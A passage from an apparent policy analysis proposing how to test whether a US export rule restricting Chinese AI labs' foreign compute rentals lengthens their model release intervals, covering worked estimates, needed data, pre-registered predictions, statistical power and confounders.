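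Suppose one lab rented 60 percent of its compute abroad and another rented 10 percent. The interval between base models grows from six months to ten at the first lab and from six to seven at the second. The first lab's interval grew by three months more, and its rental share was 50 percentage points higher, so β is six months (3 / 0.5). If the first lab lost 40 percent of its compute and the second lost 5 percent, the first went through 0.66 more halvings, and each halving caused a delay of 4.5 months (3 / 0.66).

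A researcher would need four kinds of data:

- each lab's rented share, measured by mid-2026, before Nvidia began restricting rentals in early November
- each lab's total compute in every quarter, including Chinese chips and licensed rentals
- the dates of new base models, and their scores on tests that the labs cannot see in advance
- BIS's licensing decisions for data centers that serve Chinese companies

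The rented share is the hardest to get, since there are no public figures covering every lab. MiniMax and Z.AI publish accounts as listed companies, but the other labs' shares would have to be estimated from contracts and reporting. Labs also have a new reason to hide what they rent.

Researchers should record their predictions before February 17, 2027, when the grace period for existing data centers ends. A new model takes roughly 6 to 18 months to develop, so the effect should appear in models released between about August 2027 and August 2028. The thresholds here are illustrative:

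| What to check | Prediction or rule |
|---|---|
| January 2025 to October 2026 | Release intervals changed by similar amounts at labs that rented a lot and labs that rented little |
| Compute by mid-2027 | Labs that rented a lot lose at least 30 percent relative to the others; otherwise the test does not count |
| Base models from August 2027 to August 2028, if compute matters a great deal | Intervals lengthen by at least three months more at labs that rented a lot |
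| The same models, if compute matters little | The difference is one month or less |

If the relative loss of compute is 30 percent, a three-month difference means about six months per halving of compute, and a one-month difference means about two. A difference between one and three months would be inconclusive. Without the compute requirement, readers could mistake a rule that labs evaded for proof that compute doesn't matter.

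With so few labs, chance alone could produce a striking result. If three of the seven main developers count as heavy renters, there are 35 ways to choose three labs out of seven. The p-value is 1/35, or 2.9 percent, only if all three heavy renters slow down more than each of the other four labs. If even one of those four slows down more than one of the heavy renters, the p-value rises to at least 5.7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold.

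The labs that rent most may also differ in other ways. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese labs' compute, particularly at start-ups. If start-ups rent more and run short of money in 2027, the researcher would mistake the effects of that shortage for effects of the rule. American labs' safeguards against distillation create a similar problem because they arrived at the same time. The researcher could compare labs with similar funding and similar use of distillation, but that would leave even fewer labs in the study.

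The rule can also affect labs that rented little. Moonshot may have to rent from Alibaba or Tencent, which would then have fewer chips for their own models or could raise their rental prices. That would slow the comparison group and make the rule's effect look too small. Comparing labs by their actual loss of compute would correct part of this error.

The rule was also expected. Days before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as "long-awaited", so some labs may have changed their plans months earlier. Besides restricting rentals, the rule made it harder, according to Morrison Foerster, for some chip designers to show foreign factories that their processors are not restricted AI chips, which could reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips to labs that never rented abroad. BIS is taking comments until January 19,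 2027, and could still change the threshold.
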